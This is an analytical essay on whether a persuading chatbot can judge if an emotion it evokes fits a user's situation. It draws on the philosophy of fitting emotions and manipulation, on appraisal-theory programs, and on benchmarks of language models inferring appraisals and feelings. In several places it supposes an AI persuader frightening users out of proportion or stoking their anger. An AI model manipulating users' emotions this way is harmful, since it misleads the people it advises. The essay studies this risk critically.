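# Can a persuading AI know whether an emotion it evokes fits the user's situation?

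## What does it mean for an emotion to fit, and what must a persuader know to tell?

An emotional appeal is an attempt to change what someone believes or does by arousing a feeling in them. For example, a charity might print a photograph of a hungry child, or a doctor might tell a smoker that his scan ought to frighten him. Dow notes in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions* (2019) that the first extended discussion of the emotions in Western philosophy is in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, a work on how speakers win over an audience. Conversational AI systems can now make emotional appeals too. People ask chatbots about jobs, illnesses and marriages, and a reply can alarm, reassure or shame the reader.

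Some emotional appeals seem proper and others seem manipulative. People often tell them apart by asking whether the emotion fits the facts. By this test, it is legitimate to frighten someone about a real danger but not about an invented one. Applying the test requires knowing the person's situation, and a chatbot often has only a few lines of text to go on. How serious a handicap this is depends on what it means for an emotion to fit.

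### Fitting emotions

Philosophers call an emotion "fitting" when it is what people would ordinarily call appropriate. Naar gives two everyday cases in *The Fittingness of Emotions*. Sarah is angry at Tom for a remark, and her anger is appropriate because the remark was insulting. Wasir is afraid of a dog that poses no threat to him, so his fear is inappropriate.

Each kind of emotion presents its object as having a particular feature. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, gives the usual pairings of fear with danger, anger with offence, and sadness with loss. An emotion fits if its object really has that feature. Fear of a dog, for example, fits only if the dog is dangerous.

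Fit also depends on an emotion's strength and timing. Mason argues in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that the strength of a fitting emotion must be proportional to its object. If Josephine feels only slightly ashamed of something very shameful, her shame has the right target but does not fit. In *The Appropriateness of Political Emotions*, Szanto and Tietjen (2025) describe anger that fits as an immediate response to a wilful offence but may stop fitting once the offender has sincerely apologised. An adviser could therefore pick the right emotion for a situation and still go wrong by evoking it too strongly or too late.

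Fit is easy to confuse with other merits of an emotion, such as justification, which is the support that the person's evidence gives to the emotion. Naar quotes a case from the philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni in which Bernard is elated about his wife's good health because an unreliable informant has told him of it. She is in fact well, so his elation fits by luck, but it is unjustified. If a reliable witness had told him the same thing and been wrong, his elation would have been justified but not fitting.

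Whether an emotion fits is also separate from whether it is useful. Pál-Wallin imagines a hiker who meets an aggressive brown bear. Fear fits if the bear is about to attack and the hiker wants to go on living, but it may also make escape less likely. In Mason's example, an evil demon credibly threatens to torture you unless you feel ashamed of something that is not shameful. The shame would be useful, but it would not fit. Similarly, a smoker frightened by a persuader may quit, and quitting may save his life, but his quitting does not show that the danger was as great as he felt it to be.

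Fit is also distinct from moral goodness. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, whose argument Yao sets out in *The good fit* (2023), coined the phrase "moralistic fallacy" for the inference from "it would be wrong to feel this" to "this feeling does not fit". A widowed parent may have a duty to hold back grief for the children's sake, but the grief still fits because the death is a sorrow. Similarly, a racist joke can be funny even though it may be wrong to laugh at it.

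Yao accepts that something goes wrong in those inferences but resists the general conclusion. She argues, in the tradition of Aristotle's ethics, that people come to feel accurately only if they see the right things and are devoted to them, so calling an emotion fitting endorses it morally as well as epistemically. The dispute is unresolved, but if Yao is right, an adviser who judges whether a fear fits is also judging, at least in part, what is worth caring about.

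### Fit as the line between persuasion and manipulation

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that people can manipulate one another without lying, by sulking, tempting or playing on emotions, so an honest appeal can still be manipulative. He describes a manipulator as adjusting three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has its own ideals. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the relevant ones. Her desires should follow what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should be appropriate to the situation and draw her attention to what is important in it. For Noggle, acting manipulatively means trying to make someone fall short of these ideals, or further short than she already does.

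Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous when his wife is faithful. Noggle also gives a more everyday example. Mary has to cancel a picnic, and some sadness or regret is appropriate. Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her instead. Paul could do this without saying anything false, and he would still be manipulating Peter, because anger is the wrong emotion for what Mary did.

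Another of his examples shows that fit alone is not enough. Jill is anxious because her employer may be considering a large layoff. She and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds her of the possible layoff so that her anxiety will make her easier to bully into visiting his. Her anxiety may fit the state of her job, but it has nothing to do with where to spend the holidays. A persuader has to ask both whether an emotion fits and whether it bears on the decision.

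Noggle defines manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do. The abstract of *Manipulative Actions* specifies that the emotion must be less than ideal "as the manipulator sees it", so on this account a persuader who sincerely but wrongly believes that a fear fits does not manipulate anyone. A chatbot might frighten people without having formed any view about whether the fear fits, and the definition would not count that as manipulation. Philosophers who treat manipulation as a form of carelessness try to address this problem.

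Critics have also found the definition too broad. If someone appeals to a friend's self-interest so effectively that the friend acts more selfishly than she should, the friend has fallen short of an ideal, but it seems wrong to say she was manipulated. One repair restricts manipulation to shortfalls that go against the person's own interests, although the connection with self-interest turns out to be more complicated than that. If some version of this repair is right, a persuader who wants to avoid manipulating someone needs to know what is in that person's interests.

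Dow gives reasons against leaving emotion out of arguments altogether, which a cautious designer might conclude an AI should do. He holds that persuasion should work by giving people grounds that help to justify the conclusion, but that it need not be dispassionate. He adds that requiring dispassionate argument would raise the standing of white middle-class men in public debate and push aside speakers with more emotive styles.

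Dow's main example is Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech for women's rights in Akron, Ohio. He reconstructs it as an argument in which emotions supply some of the premises. Women plough, reap and carry as much as men do, so they contribute impressively to society, and the listener feels admiration. Treating such contributors as inferiors is unjust, and the listener feels indignation. The opponents are confused men who fear that women will take more than their share, which invites ridicule. One should not oppose a cause when opposing it is unjust and absurd, so the listener should not oppose votes for women.

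Dow says such an argument justifies its conclusion only if listeners draw the conclusion because they take the premises to be true or likely. The premises must themselves have some justification, and listeners must accept them rather than merely entertain them. An emotional appeal is therefore as legitimate as the emotion is justified, and much depends on the grounds the speaker gives for the emotion.

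Strictly speaking, then, Dow requires that the emotion be justified, not that it fit. If a speaker presents good evidence of a danger that later proves unreal, the persuasion was proper even though the audience's fear did not fit. Ominous music can evoke a fitting fear if the danger happens to be real, but it gives the audience no grounds for that fear. Dow's standard is easier for a chatbot to meet than a standard of fit, because a chatbot can give grounds for an emotion in cases where it cannot establish that the emotion fits. Those grounds must still concern the particular user.

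### Why fit depends on the person

Mason defines fittingness as a relation between an object, a response and an agent: the object merits that response from that agent. With insulting remarks and harmless dogs it is easy to overlook the agent. Suppose instead that a firm is closing one of its offices. For an employee with heavy debts and few other prospects, the closure is a threat. For a colleague who has been waiting for a reason to leave, it is a release. Fear fits for one of them and relief for the other, although the event is the same. (Psychologists make a related observation about felt emotions when they explain them by appraisal, a person's evaluation of an event in the light of their own goals.)

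Philosophers disagree about how deep this dependence goes. On the most widespread view, an emotion fits when it represents its object accurately. Fear represents its object as dangerous, much as a belief represents the world as being a certain way, so fear fits when its object is dangerous. Mason observes that part of the view's appeal is that it explains a rather obscure notion by a clearer one. On this view, a persuader has to know whether the danger is real and how large it is. Even this requires knowledge of the user, because how dangerous something is depends on whom it affects. A drop in income that would ruin one household would barely trouble another.

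Pál-Wallin rejects the view. He doubts that emotions represent anything, and he argues that even if they do, the accuracy of one component need not settle whether the whole emotion fits. He thinks emotions are ways of engaging with the world that express people's cares, concerns and commitments. Whether an emotion fits is then relative to the agent, and settling it means considering "the full range of the particular agent's evaluative orientation". His remark that the hiker's fear fits *if* she still wants to live also suggests this. On this account, a persuader would have to know what a person cares about and how those concerns relate to each other, which few people could claim to know completely even about their spouses.

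Mason takes a middle position. In one example, Tony's fear correctly represents something as mildly dangerous, but he can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away from it, so the fear as a whole seems out of proportion. Mason concludes that an emotion fits only if it represents its object accurately and the balance of the right kind of reasons supports its motivation. A persuader would then also have to know whether the urge that comes with the emotion makes sense for this person.

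The views differ most clearly over people with unusual priorities. One example is a woman who sincerely does not care about money and is calm although she is about to lose most of her pension. If poverty would harm her whatever she thinks of it, a defender of accurate representation can say that her calm is a mistake. On Pál-Wallin's view, it may not be. Szanto and Tietjen, who write about political emotions, offer a test closer to his, which is whether an emotion mirrors what really matters to the people who feel it. The word "really" leaves room for error, because someone can be swept into an emotion that does not reflect anything they care about.

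On either view, a chatbot must find out about the user, but the views differ in how much it must find out. If an emotion fits when it accurately represents the situation, the chatbot must know the user's circumstances, such as savings, health, dependents and alternatives. If fit depends on the user's concerns, it must also know what the user stands to gain or lose, given what they care about.

### A redundancy offer

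A user writes: "My company is offering voluntary redundancy and I must answer by Friday. I'm 52. What should I do?" Voluntary redundancy means that an employer pays staff who agree to give up their jobs. The AI could evoke fear of staying by writing that people who turn down a first offer sometimes later lose their jobs on worse terms, and that looking for work at 52 is hard.

The object of this fear is staying, and the fear fits if staying is dangerous for this user. That depends on a good many facts:

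- whether the company is likely to impose compulsory cuts later, whether those would reach this user's post, and what it would then pay;
- how large the present offer is, and what accepting it does to the user's pension and other entitlements;
- the user's savings, debts and health, the people who depend on their income, and any other income in the household;
- how easily someone with this user's skills could find comparable work nearby, now or in a year's time;
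- what the job means to the user, and what they would do with their time if they left it.

The message supplies an age, a deadline and the word "voluntary", and none of these settles any item on the list.

Suppose two people at the same company send exactly these words, and the chance of compulsory cuts next year is one in three, with a smaller payment for those who go. The first user rents a flat, supports two children and has skills that only one other local employer wants. The second owns a house outright, has ample savings and stays because they enjoy the work. Considerable fear of staying fits the first user's situation, while the second risks disappointment at worst.

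Even in the first case the AI could go wrong. If the other employer is not hiring, leaving is dangerous too, perhaps more dangerous than staying. A reply that dwelt on the risk of staying would then evoke a fitting fear but give it too much weight in the decision. Jack did something cruder to Jill with a fear that had no bearing on her choice. Here the fear is relevant, but the user also needs to see the danger of leaving.

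### What the user feels, what people feel, and what fits

Three questions are easy to confuse: what this user feels about the offer, what people in this position would typically feel, and which emotion fits. The user may be relieved, most people who receive such an offer may be anxious, and the fitting emotion may be moderate fear of one option together with some hope about the other.

A user's feeling does not settle whether an emotion fits. Dow illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Michael Brady. A bull in your field has sharp horns and is advancing fast, which gives you good reason to think it dangerous. Your fear is not additional evidence of the danger. Similarly, a user's dread of staying at a company does not make the company more likely to cut jobs. The dread may hint to an outsider that the user has noticed something, such as a hiring freeze, so it would be sensible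 to ask. But the hiring freeze would then be what bears on whether the dread fits.

Typical feelings are no substitute either, because they average over people whose savings and feelings about their work differ widely. A majority can also be wrong about a risk. There may not even be a precise answer to which emotion fits. Noggle concedes that philosophers have no well-established criteria for which emotion is appropriate in every situation, and that reasonable people disagree over whether a case calls for anger or annoyance, or for hope or worry. Some uncertainty about the user's case would remain even if the AI had every item on the list.

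### What "know" asks for

If knowing that an emotion fits required certainty, nobody could know that an emotion fits a redundancy offer, not even the user or their oldest friend, because the answer depends partly on what the company does next year. Requiring certainty would therefore not help us tell good advisers from bad ones.

A more reasonable demand is justified belief, which means that the adviser has evidence about this person that supports its judgement, even though the judgement could be false. Another is that the adviser's probabilities are well calibrated. If it puts the chance that a fear fits at 70 per cent in many cases, the fear should fit in about 70 per cent of them.

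The one-in-three chance of compulsory cuts is part of the user's situation, and is separate from the AI's uncertainty about that situation. A risk of that size to one's livelihood is itself a danger, so some fear may fit even if the cuts never come. The AI may not know whether the chance is one in three or one in thirty, or whether losing the job would be a calamity for this user or an inconvenience. Asking about the user's savings can reduce the AI's uncertainty, but it doesn't change the chance of cuts.

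A chatbot can also be well calibrated without being able to tell one user from another. Suppose fear of staying fits for 40 of every 100 people who send the message above. A chatbot that answered "40 per cent" each time would be perfectly calibrated, but if it evoked the fear in all of them, it would frighten 60 of every 100 without cause. The probability has to rise for the tenant with two children and fall for the owner of the paid-off house, so the AI needs some way of telling which of them it is talking to.

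## Can fit be worked out by appraising the situation?

A chatbot that has read only a three-sentence message about voluntary redundancy cannot tell whether the user is a tenant with two children or owns a paid-off house. But if emotions follow from situations by rules, a program given the facts of someone's situation could apply those rules to work out the emotion. Appraisal theory, from psychology, supplies such rules, and computer scientists have been building programs based on it for more than thirty years.

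### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theorists hold that an event does not cause fear or relief by itself. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, trace an emotion to the way a person interprets their own relation to what is going on around them. Theorists disagree about the full list of dimensions on which people make this evaluation. Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, work with five that appear in most versions:

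- relevance: whether the event matters to anything the person wants or needs;
- congruence: whether it helps or hinders them;
- certainty: how clear the situation is, and how predictable its consequences are;
- control: whether they can change the situation or adapt to it;
- accountability: who or what is responsible for it.

Each emotion corresponds to a pattern of answers. Fear goes with an event that threatens something the person wants, has an uncertain outcome, and is largely outside their control. Anger is more likely if someone else is to blame and treated the person unfairly.

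A persuader might want to use the theory because the features that philosophers say emotions present, such as danger and offence, look much like patterns of appraisal. A danger, for instance, is roughly a harm that matters to someone, is fairly likely and is hard to avert. A program that got the appraisals right might therefore tell when fear fits.

### Writing the rules by hand

*The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, sets out an influential set of rules. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) classes it with the rule-based models, which use fixed definitions to turn appraisals into emotions. Marsella and Gratch note that Ortony, Clore and Collins concentrated on sorting emotions by their appraisals and did not address how appraisals change as events unfold.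 Gratch and Marsella (2004) had already named the book among the theories behind their own framework, which does try to explain these changes.

The resulting program is called EMA, short for "emotion and adaptation". Its developers illustrate it with a pigeon that flew in through a window while they were filming two actors for a study of gestures. Within 2.6 seconds, one of the actors appeared surprised, then frightened, then ready to hit the bird with an umbrella, and finally relieved and concerned for the bird.

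To model such an episode, EMA keeps a running description of the situation. The description contains statements about the world (the bird is approaching, the umbrella is raised), actions with their preconditions and effects, probabilities, and a utility for each state, which measures how much the person wants or does not want it. When the actor is ready to strike, injury has a negative utility, an attack by the bird would cause injury, and a strike with the umbrella would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the bird.

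EMA computes the appraisals from this description. It gets an event's desirability from the utilities and its likelihood from the probabilities. Control depends on whether the person has a plan that would work, and blame depends on who caused the event and whether they meant to. Certain combinations of appraisals then produce certain emotions.

The emotion prompts a response that psychologists call coping. Coping changes the description, and the program then appraises the new one. Raising the umbrella is one form of coping. Marsella and Gratch also include mental forms, such as giving up a goal or wishing a belief away.

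### The redundancy offer, step by step

A toy version of such a program shows how the redundancy message could lead to opposite emotions. Its figures are invented, and its two rules are much simpler than EMA's. Harm is scored from 0 to 100.

fear = harm × probability of the harm

relief = expected harm × fall in its probability

Marta and Owen are both 52, work for the same company and send the same message. The chance of compulsory cuts is again one in three. Marta is the tenant with two children, and her savings would last two months. Owen owns his house and wants to stop working. His savings would last six years, but his pension does not start until he is 60, so he has resigned himself to two more years in a job he dislikes. The redundancy payment would cover those two years.

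| Step | Marta | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a steady income until her children leave school | to stop working soon |
| Relevance | high | high |
| Congruence | the offer is a sign that her income is at risk | the offer removes what kept him in the job |
| Certainty | one chance in three of losing her job | he can leave if he accepts |
| Control | low, because only one other local employer wants her skills | high |
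| Accountability | the company | the company |
| Calculation | harm of 90 × 1/3 | harm of 40 × a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0 |
| Output | fear, 30 | relief, 36 |

The program can also appraise leaving. Suppose Marta has a two-in-three chance of long unemployment if she leaves, and the redundancy payment reduces the harm of that from 90 to 75. The program then calculates her fear of leaving as 50, well above her fear of staying. A chatbot that frightened her about staying would push her towards the greater danger.

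Savings are only part of the difference between them. Suppose Owen has the same savings but loves his work, so losing the job would be a harm of 24. He would then feel a mild fear of 8 instead of relief. The program therefore needs information about what Owen wants, which it could not get from his bank statements.

### Inferring preferences from a choice

Houlihan and colleagues built a program that infers a person's goals from something the person has done, so nobody has to state them. Their setting is *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two players face a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each secretly chooses to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

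The program starts from a model of how players choose. Each player wants money but may also dislike taking more than a fair share, and may dislike ending up behind. The expected utility of a choice *a* is

EU(a) = Σ π(b) × ( w₁·v(M − m) − w₂·v(A) − w₃·v(D) )

The sum runs over the opponent's two possible choices *b*, and π(b) is how likely the player thinks each one is. M is the money won and m is what the player had expected to win. A is how far the player finishes ahead of the opponent, and D is how far behind. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how much the player cares about each of these. The function v shrinks large sums, because a second $50,000 means less to people than the first. The full version adds terms for reputation, since the players are on television.

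Players are more likely to make choices with higher expected utility, but they do not always do so:

P(a | w, π) ∝ exp(λ·EU(a))

The larger λ is, the more reliably a player picks the better option. Houlihan and colleagues then run the model backwards with Bayes's rule, which revises a starting estimate in the light of evidence:

P(w, π | a) ∝ P(a | w, π) × P(w, π)

If Arthur splits, the program infers that he probably cares less about money, and more about not taking an unfair share, than if he had stolen. It also infers that he probably expected his opponent to split.

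When the opponent's choice is revealed, the program computes the appraisals. These include the utility Arthur achieved, the prediction error (that utility minus the utility he expected), and counterfactuals, which compare the result with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. The program then calculates the intensity of each of 20 emotions as a weighted sum of the appraisals, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Houlihan and colleagues estimated the weights from the predictions of 554 people who had seen the players' choices and the size of the pot.

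They then compared the program's predictions with those of 1,512 other people about 20 players, each introduced by a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.854. When the researchers removed its ability to learn about players from their choices, it still scored 0.762.

Much of this agreement comes from predicting what anyone would feel after winning or losing a pot of money. Houlihan and colleagues also tested how well the program predicted the differences between players in the same situation. Observers expected the engineer, for instance, to be more envious than a city councilman when each had chosen to split the pot and the opponent had stolen it. On these differences, the full program scored 0.439 and the reduced one 0.089. A persuader needs to distinguish between people such as Marta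 and Owen, but a program can do well on average while hardly doing so.

To help the program account for differences between players, the researchers gave it other observers' ratings of how much each player cared about money, fairness and reputation. They left fear and hope out of the 20 emotions because they were studying reactions to a known outcome, but most appeals about a redundancy offer would be to fear or hope.

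### Language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Modern chatbots run on language models, which contain no hand-written rules for appraisal. But these models learn from text, and may have learned how appraisals connect to emotions. Yeo and Jaidka (2025) tested this in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* with stories about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which characters play the game show, negotiate a business deal or decide whether to commit to a relationship.

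In each story, Yeo and Jaidka varied what the two characters chose, whether the main character considered the outcome fair, and whom that character held responsible. With three wordings of each story, there were 432 prompts. They asked four models (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's o3-mini) to pick the main character's most likely emotion from a list of six.

The models gave the answer predicted by appraisal theory 52 to 58 per cent of the time, against about 17 per cent for guessing. Their ratings of how strongly the character felt each emotion depended on the outcome and its fairness, but responsibility made little difference. Appraisal theory predicts that a betrayed character will be angriest when he blames the person who betrayed him, but the ratings did not show this.

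Some models also tied anger to unfairness with little regard for context. If a story said the character considered the outcome unfair, Gemma rated him as very angry, whatever the outcome. Yeo and Jaidka interpret this as a shortcut that replaces reasoning about the situation. A chatbot with the same habit might respond to the word "unfair" in a message about a redundancy offer by stoking the user's anger, even if the user stood to gain from the offer.

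In another 150 prompts, the researchers gave the models an emotion and asked what had happened. The models tended to attribute both anger and disappointment to being betrayed after cooperating. They rarely chose the outcome in which both characters defected, although that outcome also left both with nothing.

These results give limited evidence about current chatbots. Three of the models were small, and the correct answers came from theory rather than from real people reporting what they had felt. The stories also stated what the character thought about fairness, so inferring anger from that was reasonable.

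### CAREBench

CAREBench avoids some of these problems by using real events. Sun and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent, emotionally significant event in their lives. An AI system helped assemble their answers into narratives of about 95 words. The narrators then answered an open question on each of the five dimensions and rated 22 specific statements, such as "This situation is under my control". Finally, they reported which emotions they had felt and how strongly.

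For 500 of the narratives, five other people each read the text and answered the same questions as if they were the narrator. Sun and colleagues gave the same tasks to six models. Two were commercial (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2), and two were general-purpose open models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B). The other two had extra training, PsyLLM on counselling dialogues and EmoLLaMA on emotional texts.

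| | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | PsyLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal error (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Error on strength of positive emotion | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.239 |
| Error on strength of negative emotion | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 | 0.284 |
| Positive emotions identified (higher is better) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 | 0.441 |
| Negative emotions identified (higher is better) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.593 |

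Three models came closer to the narrators' own appraisals than the average human observer did. PsyLLM came closest, although it was worse than Claude and GPT-5.2 at naming the emotions that followed. The other three models had larger errors than the human observers.

However, beating these observers is a low standard. An error of 0.36 of the five-point scale is almost one and a half points. A program that always chose the middle point would have had an error of about 0.35 if the narrators' ratings had been spread evenly across the scale. This comparison is rough because the real ratings were lopsided on some statements. The observers were also strangers who had read only one paragraph, and their ratings, too, were usually far from the narrators' own.

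The scores for identifying emotions combine how many of the chosen emotions were right with how many of the narrator's emotions were found. The models did better than people on negative emotions and worse on positive ones. When narrators had felt hopeful, human observers detected the hope 60 per cent of the time, Claude 43 per cent and GPT-5.2 32 per cent. The gap depends partly on the scoring, since Claude slightly outperforms the human observers on positive emotions too if all the narratives are pooled. Still, a model that tends to overlook hope could give a one-sided account of a redundancy offer.

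The models had most trouble with accountability, control and certainty. They were good at judging whether an event mattered to the narrator, but that is a coarse judgement. On the more specific statement that the situation related to the narrator's goals and plans, Claude's error was 0.500, compared with 0.442 for human observers. Claude was also slightly worse than people at judging whether narrators could decide to stay in a situation or leave it, which is close to the question someone faces when offered redundancy.

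### What happens when models reason about appraisals

Most models did worse when they first thought through the appraisals. Sun and colleagues had the models answer the five open questions as if they were the narrator, and then added those answers to the narrative. Claude's appraisal error rose by 0.017 and GPT-5.2's by 0.011, and GPT-5.2's score for identifying negative emotions fell by about 0.10. Llama's appraisal error, however, fell.

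When the researchers added the narrators' answers to the open questions, appraisal errors fell for all six models. In another experiment, they replaced a narrator's reasoning with that of an observer who had appraised the event differently. Ratings from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen tended to shift in the same direction as the human ratings, while EmoLLaMA's hardly moved. The better models can evidently use information about how a person sees an event, but they are poor at inferring it themselves.

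Sun and colleagues suggest that one cause is exaggeration. A basketball fan whose team had lost explained that he had not been in control because he was watching from home. Claude, answering for him, wrote that he had felt "completely powerless and frustrated". The models did not always exaggerate. When a narrator said that the death of a friend's elderly mother had neither helped nor hurt them, Claude gave nearly the same answer, while the human observer wrote that it had hurt them. But a persuader that infers a stronger feeling than the user has could evoke more fear than the situation warrants.

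It would help if a model could recognise the cases in which people are likely to differ. Sun and colleagues tested this in the four open models by asking each the same questions repeatedly and checking whether its answers varied on the same statements that divided the five human observers. The models picked out the most disputed of the 22 statements between 3.4 and 5.4 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would (4.5 per cent). Adding a profile of the observer's background and personality helped Qwen a little but none of the other three. The researchers did not run this test on Claude or GPT-5.2. For the open models, at least, a stable answer does not show that another reader would see the event in the same way.

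### Where the goals come from

All these methods use information about goals that a persuader may not have. In EMA, the programmer assigns the utilities. EMA also assumes that everything about the present is observable, which is reasonable for someone looking at a pigeon but not for a chatbot reading about a stranger's finances. Before assembling the narratives for CAREBench, the researchers asked narrators what they had wanted or needed and how the event had left them feeling. The texts given to the models were therefore written to contain much of what the models had to infer.

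The program built by Houlihan and colleagues comes closest to working without stated goals, but it needs a choice to work from. Someone asking whether to accept redundancy has not yet made the choice that would reveal the most. Past choices may help. If Owen had applied for early retirement last year, he would probably welcome the offer. The program also needs a list of possible motives in advance. On a game show, money, fairness and reputation cover many of the motives, but a redundancy decision might depend on a sick parent, a grudge against a manager or a plan to move abroad.

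A persuader could try to get around the problem by averaging over the goals that people commonly have. But if half of those who send the redundancy message are like Marta and half are like Owen, the average output is a fear of 15 and a relief of 18, which describes neither of them. An appraisal model can still be useful, because varying its inputs shows which missing facts matter most. For this message, those are the user's savings and goals, so a chatbot could at least ask about them.

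### From what people will feel to what fits

Even a program with all the information it needed would predict what a person will feel, and a correct prediction does not establish that the feeling fits. EMA is designed to work from what the person believes, true or not. If Marta copes by wishing away her belief that cuts are likely, the program will correctly predict that she is calm, although she is in as much danger as before. CAREBench likewise treats the narrator's own appraisal as the right answer, so a model scores lower if it correctly rates an anxious narrator as having had more control than he thought. Houlihan and colleagues' program is even further from assessing fit, since it predicts what observers expect players to feel, and the researchers did not test whether the observers were right.

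Predicting feelings can also serve a persuader who does not care about fit. Chen, Houlihan and colleagues (2024), in *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind*, used the game-show program to select changes to the game that would make a player feel a chosen emotion. The probability of selecting a change I is

P(I) ∝ exp(β × expected intensity of the target emotion after I)

The larger β is, the more strongly the program favours the most effective change. Its selections had a correlation of 0.86 with those of 300 people given the same task. The formula has no term for whether the emotion fits. This did little harm in the experiment, because the changes altered the facts of the game and the resulting emotion could fit the new facts. A chatbot can change what the user believes or attends to, but not a company's plans. If it used the same formula to choose its wording, it would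 tend to select whichever sentence frightened the user most.

A natural way to bring fit into the calculation is to replace the person's beliefs with the facts:

felt emotion = f(what the person believes, what the person wants)

fitting emotion = f(what is true, what the person wants)

The second line gives the emotion that people would feel if they were right about their circumstances. Calling that emotion fitting assumes that people who appraise a situation correctly also feel what it merits, and to the right degree. This assumption is plausible for Marta's fear of losing her income, but less so for envy. Houlihan and colleagues' program associates envy with ending up behind an opponent because observers expected players to feel envy in that position. The observers may have been right about what players feel, but that doesn't settle whether the opponent's winnings merit envy. The assumption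 can also fail when an emotion is the wrong strength, as with Mason's Tony, who sees a danger correctly but whose fear is out of proportion to it.

The second line also takes the person's wants as given, which suits Pál-Wallin's view of fit better than its rivals. For the woman who is calm about losing most of her pension, a program that uses her own utilities will not output fear. If the programmer instead enters how much poverty would harm her, regardless of what she thinks of it, the program will output fear. Appraisal theory does not determine which of these values the programmer should enter.

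## Can a model tell what a user feels?

Suppose a persuader has somehow worked out which emotion fits. It still needs to know what the user already feels. The toy program put Marta's fear of staying at the company at 30. If she is hardly worried and feels a fear of 10, a warning that adds 20 would bring her fear into line with her situation. If her fear is already at 60, the same warning would push it further out of proportion, and a good adviser would try to calm her. In general:

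change needed = fitting emotion − felt emotion

An appeal can also displace a feeling the user already has. If Marta is hopeful because the other local employer has started hiring, a paragraph about unemployment could take away a hope that fits her situation.

Knowing what a user feels is not enough to tell whether the emotion fits her situation. If Marta's fear is at 60, she needs to be calmed if her situation warrants a level of 30, but alarmed if it warrants 90.

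### Filling in the missing word

One way to test whether a model can read a feeling is to hide the word someone used for it and ask the model to guess the word. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models this way on 33,679 pseudonymous Reddit posts that contained a phrase such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word. The benchmark, called EXPRESS, contains 251 different emotion words. Its posts average 259 words, much longer than the redundancy message.

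In one post, the writer has won a film role and worries that the director will discover they have no acting experience. The missing word is "afraid". The researchers removed emotion words only from certain phrasings, so this post still contains "scared", which makes the blank easier to fill.

Shu and colleagues scored the answers in three ways, including exact-word accuracy and profile accuracy. Exact-word accuracy is the share of blanks the model filled with the author's own word. Profile accuracy uses a dictionary that links words to eight basic emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive or negative sentiment. An answer counts as correct if its links match those of the author's word on all ten points, so a model can get credit for writing "furious" where the author wrote "angry".

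The F1 score gives partial credit and, like CAREBench's scores for identifying emotions, rewards answers that are both correct and complete. Suppose the dictionary links the author's word to fear, sadness and negative sentiment, but links the model's word only to fear and negative sentiment. The model's answer scores zero on both kinds of accuracy but 0.8 on F1.

| | Exact word | Full profile | F1 |
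|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 39% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 31% | 38% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, shown four similar posts with answers | 36% | 44% | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa-base | 32% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 34% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning step by step | 20% | 27% | 0.65 |
| Random profiles | – | 0.1% | 0.32 |

GPT-4o did far better than chance, but it got at least one of the ten points wrong in about 60% of posts. RoBERTa, a small 2019 model trained to fill in blanks, matched GPT-4o on exact words. Examples helped a little. Step-by-step reasoning barely changed GPT-4o's performance and made five of the seven tested models significantly worse. Similarly, thinking through the appraisals did not help most models in CAREBench.

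More text did not help either. On a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o scored the same with full posts averaging 1,353 words as with excerpts averaging 353, which already contained the words around the blank. A longer chat won't necessarily reveal more about a user's feelings, even if it reveals more about their savings or family.

The best models also overused "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed" where the authors had written words like "disheartened", "restless" or "annoyed". They often chose a weaker word too, such as "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". These errors are serious for a persuader, because someone terrified of losing their job needs a different reply from someone a little afraid of it.

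A score of 31 per cent is hard to judge because the researchers did not ask people to fill in the same blanks. They acknowledge that some words may be unpredictable even for a human reader without more context. Many of the 251 words are also close in meaning, and a model that answers "grateful" when the writer used "thankful" has largely identified the feeling. However, the posts were public, and some may have been in the models' training data, which would have inflated the scores. OpenAI, Meta and Google have all released successors to the models in the study, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

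### When experts preferred the model's word

Shu and colleagues then tested whether the model's wrong answers still fitted the posts. They took 213 posts for which GPT-4o, working from similar examples, had given a word whose profile differed from that of the author's word. Three experts on emotion read each post with both words, without knowing which word was the author's, and chose the one that fitted the text better or answered "both" or "neither".

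A majority of the three experts chose the model's word 97 times and the author's 89 times. The majority judged both words equally good 5 times, and in the other 22 cases all three experts gave different answers. They were unanimous on only 36 per cent of the posts. Their agreement score was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the experts tended to prefer the model's words, and the third tended to prefer the authors'.

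When experts chose the author's word, they most often said it fit better with other details in the post. When they chose the model's word, they tended to say it was more specific or closer to the textbook definition of an emotion.

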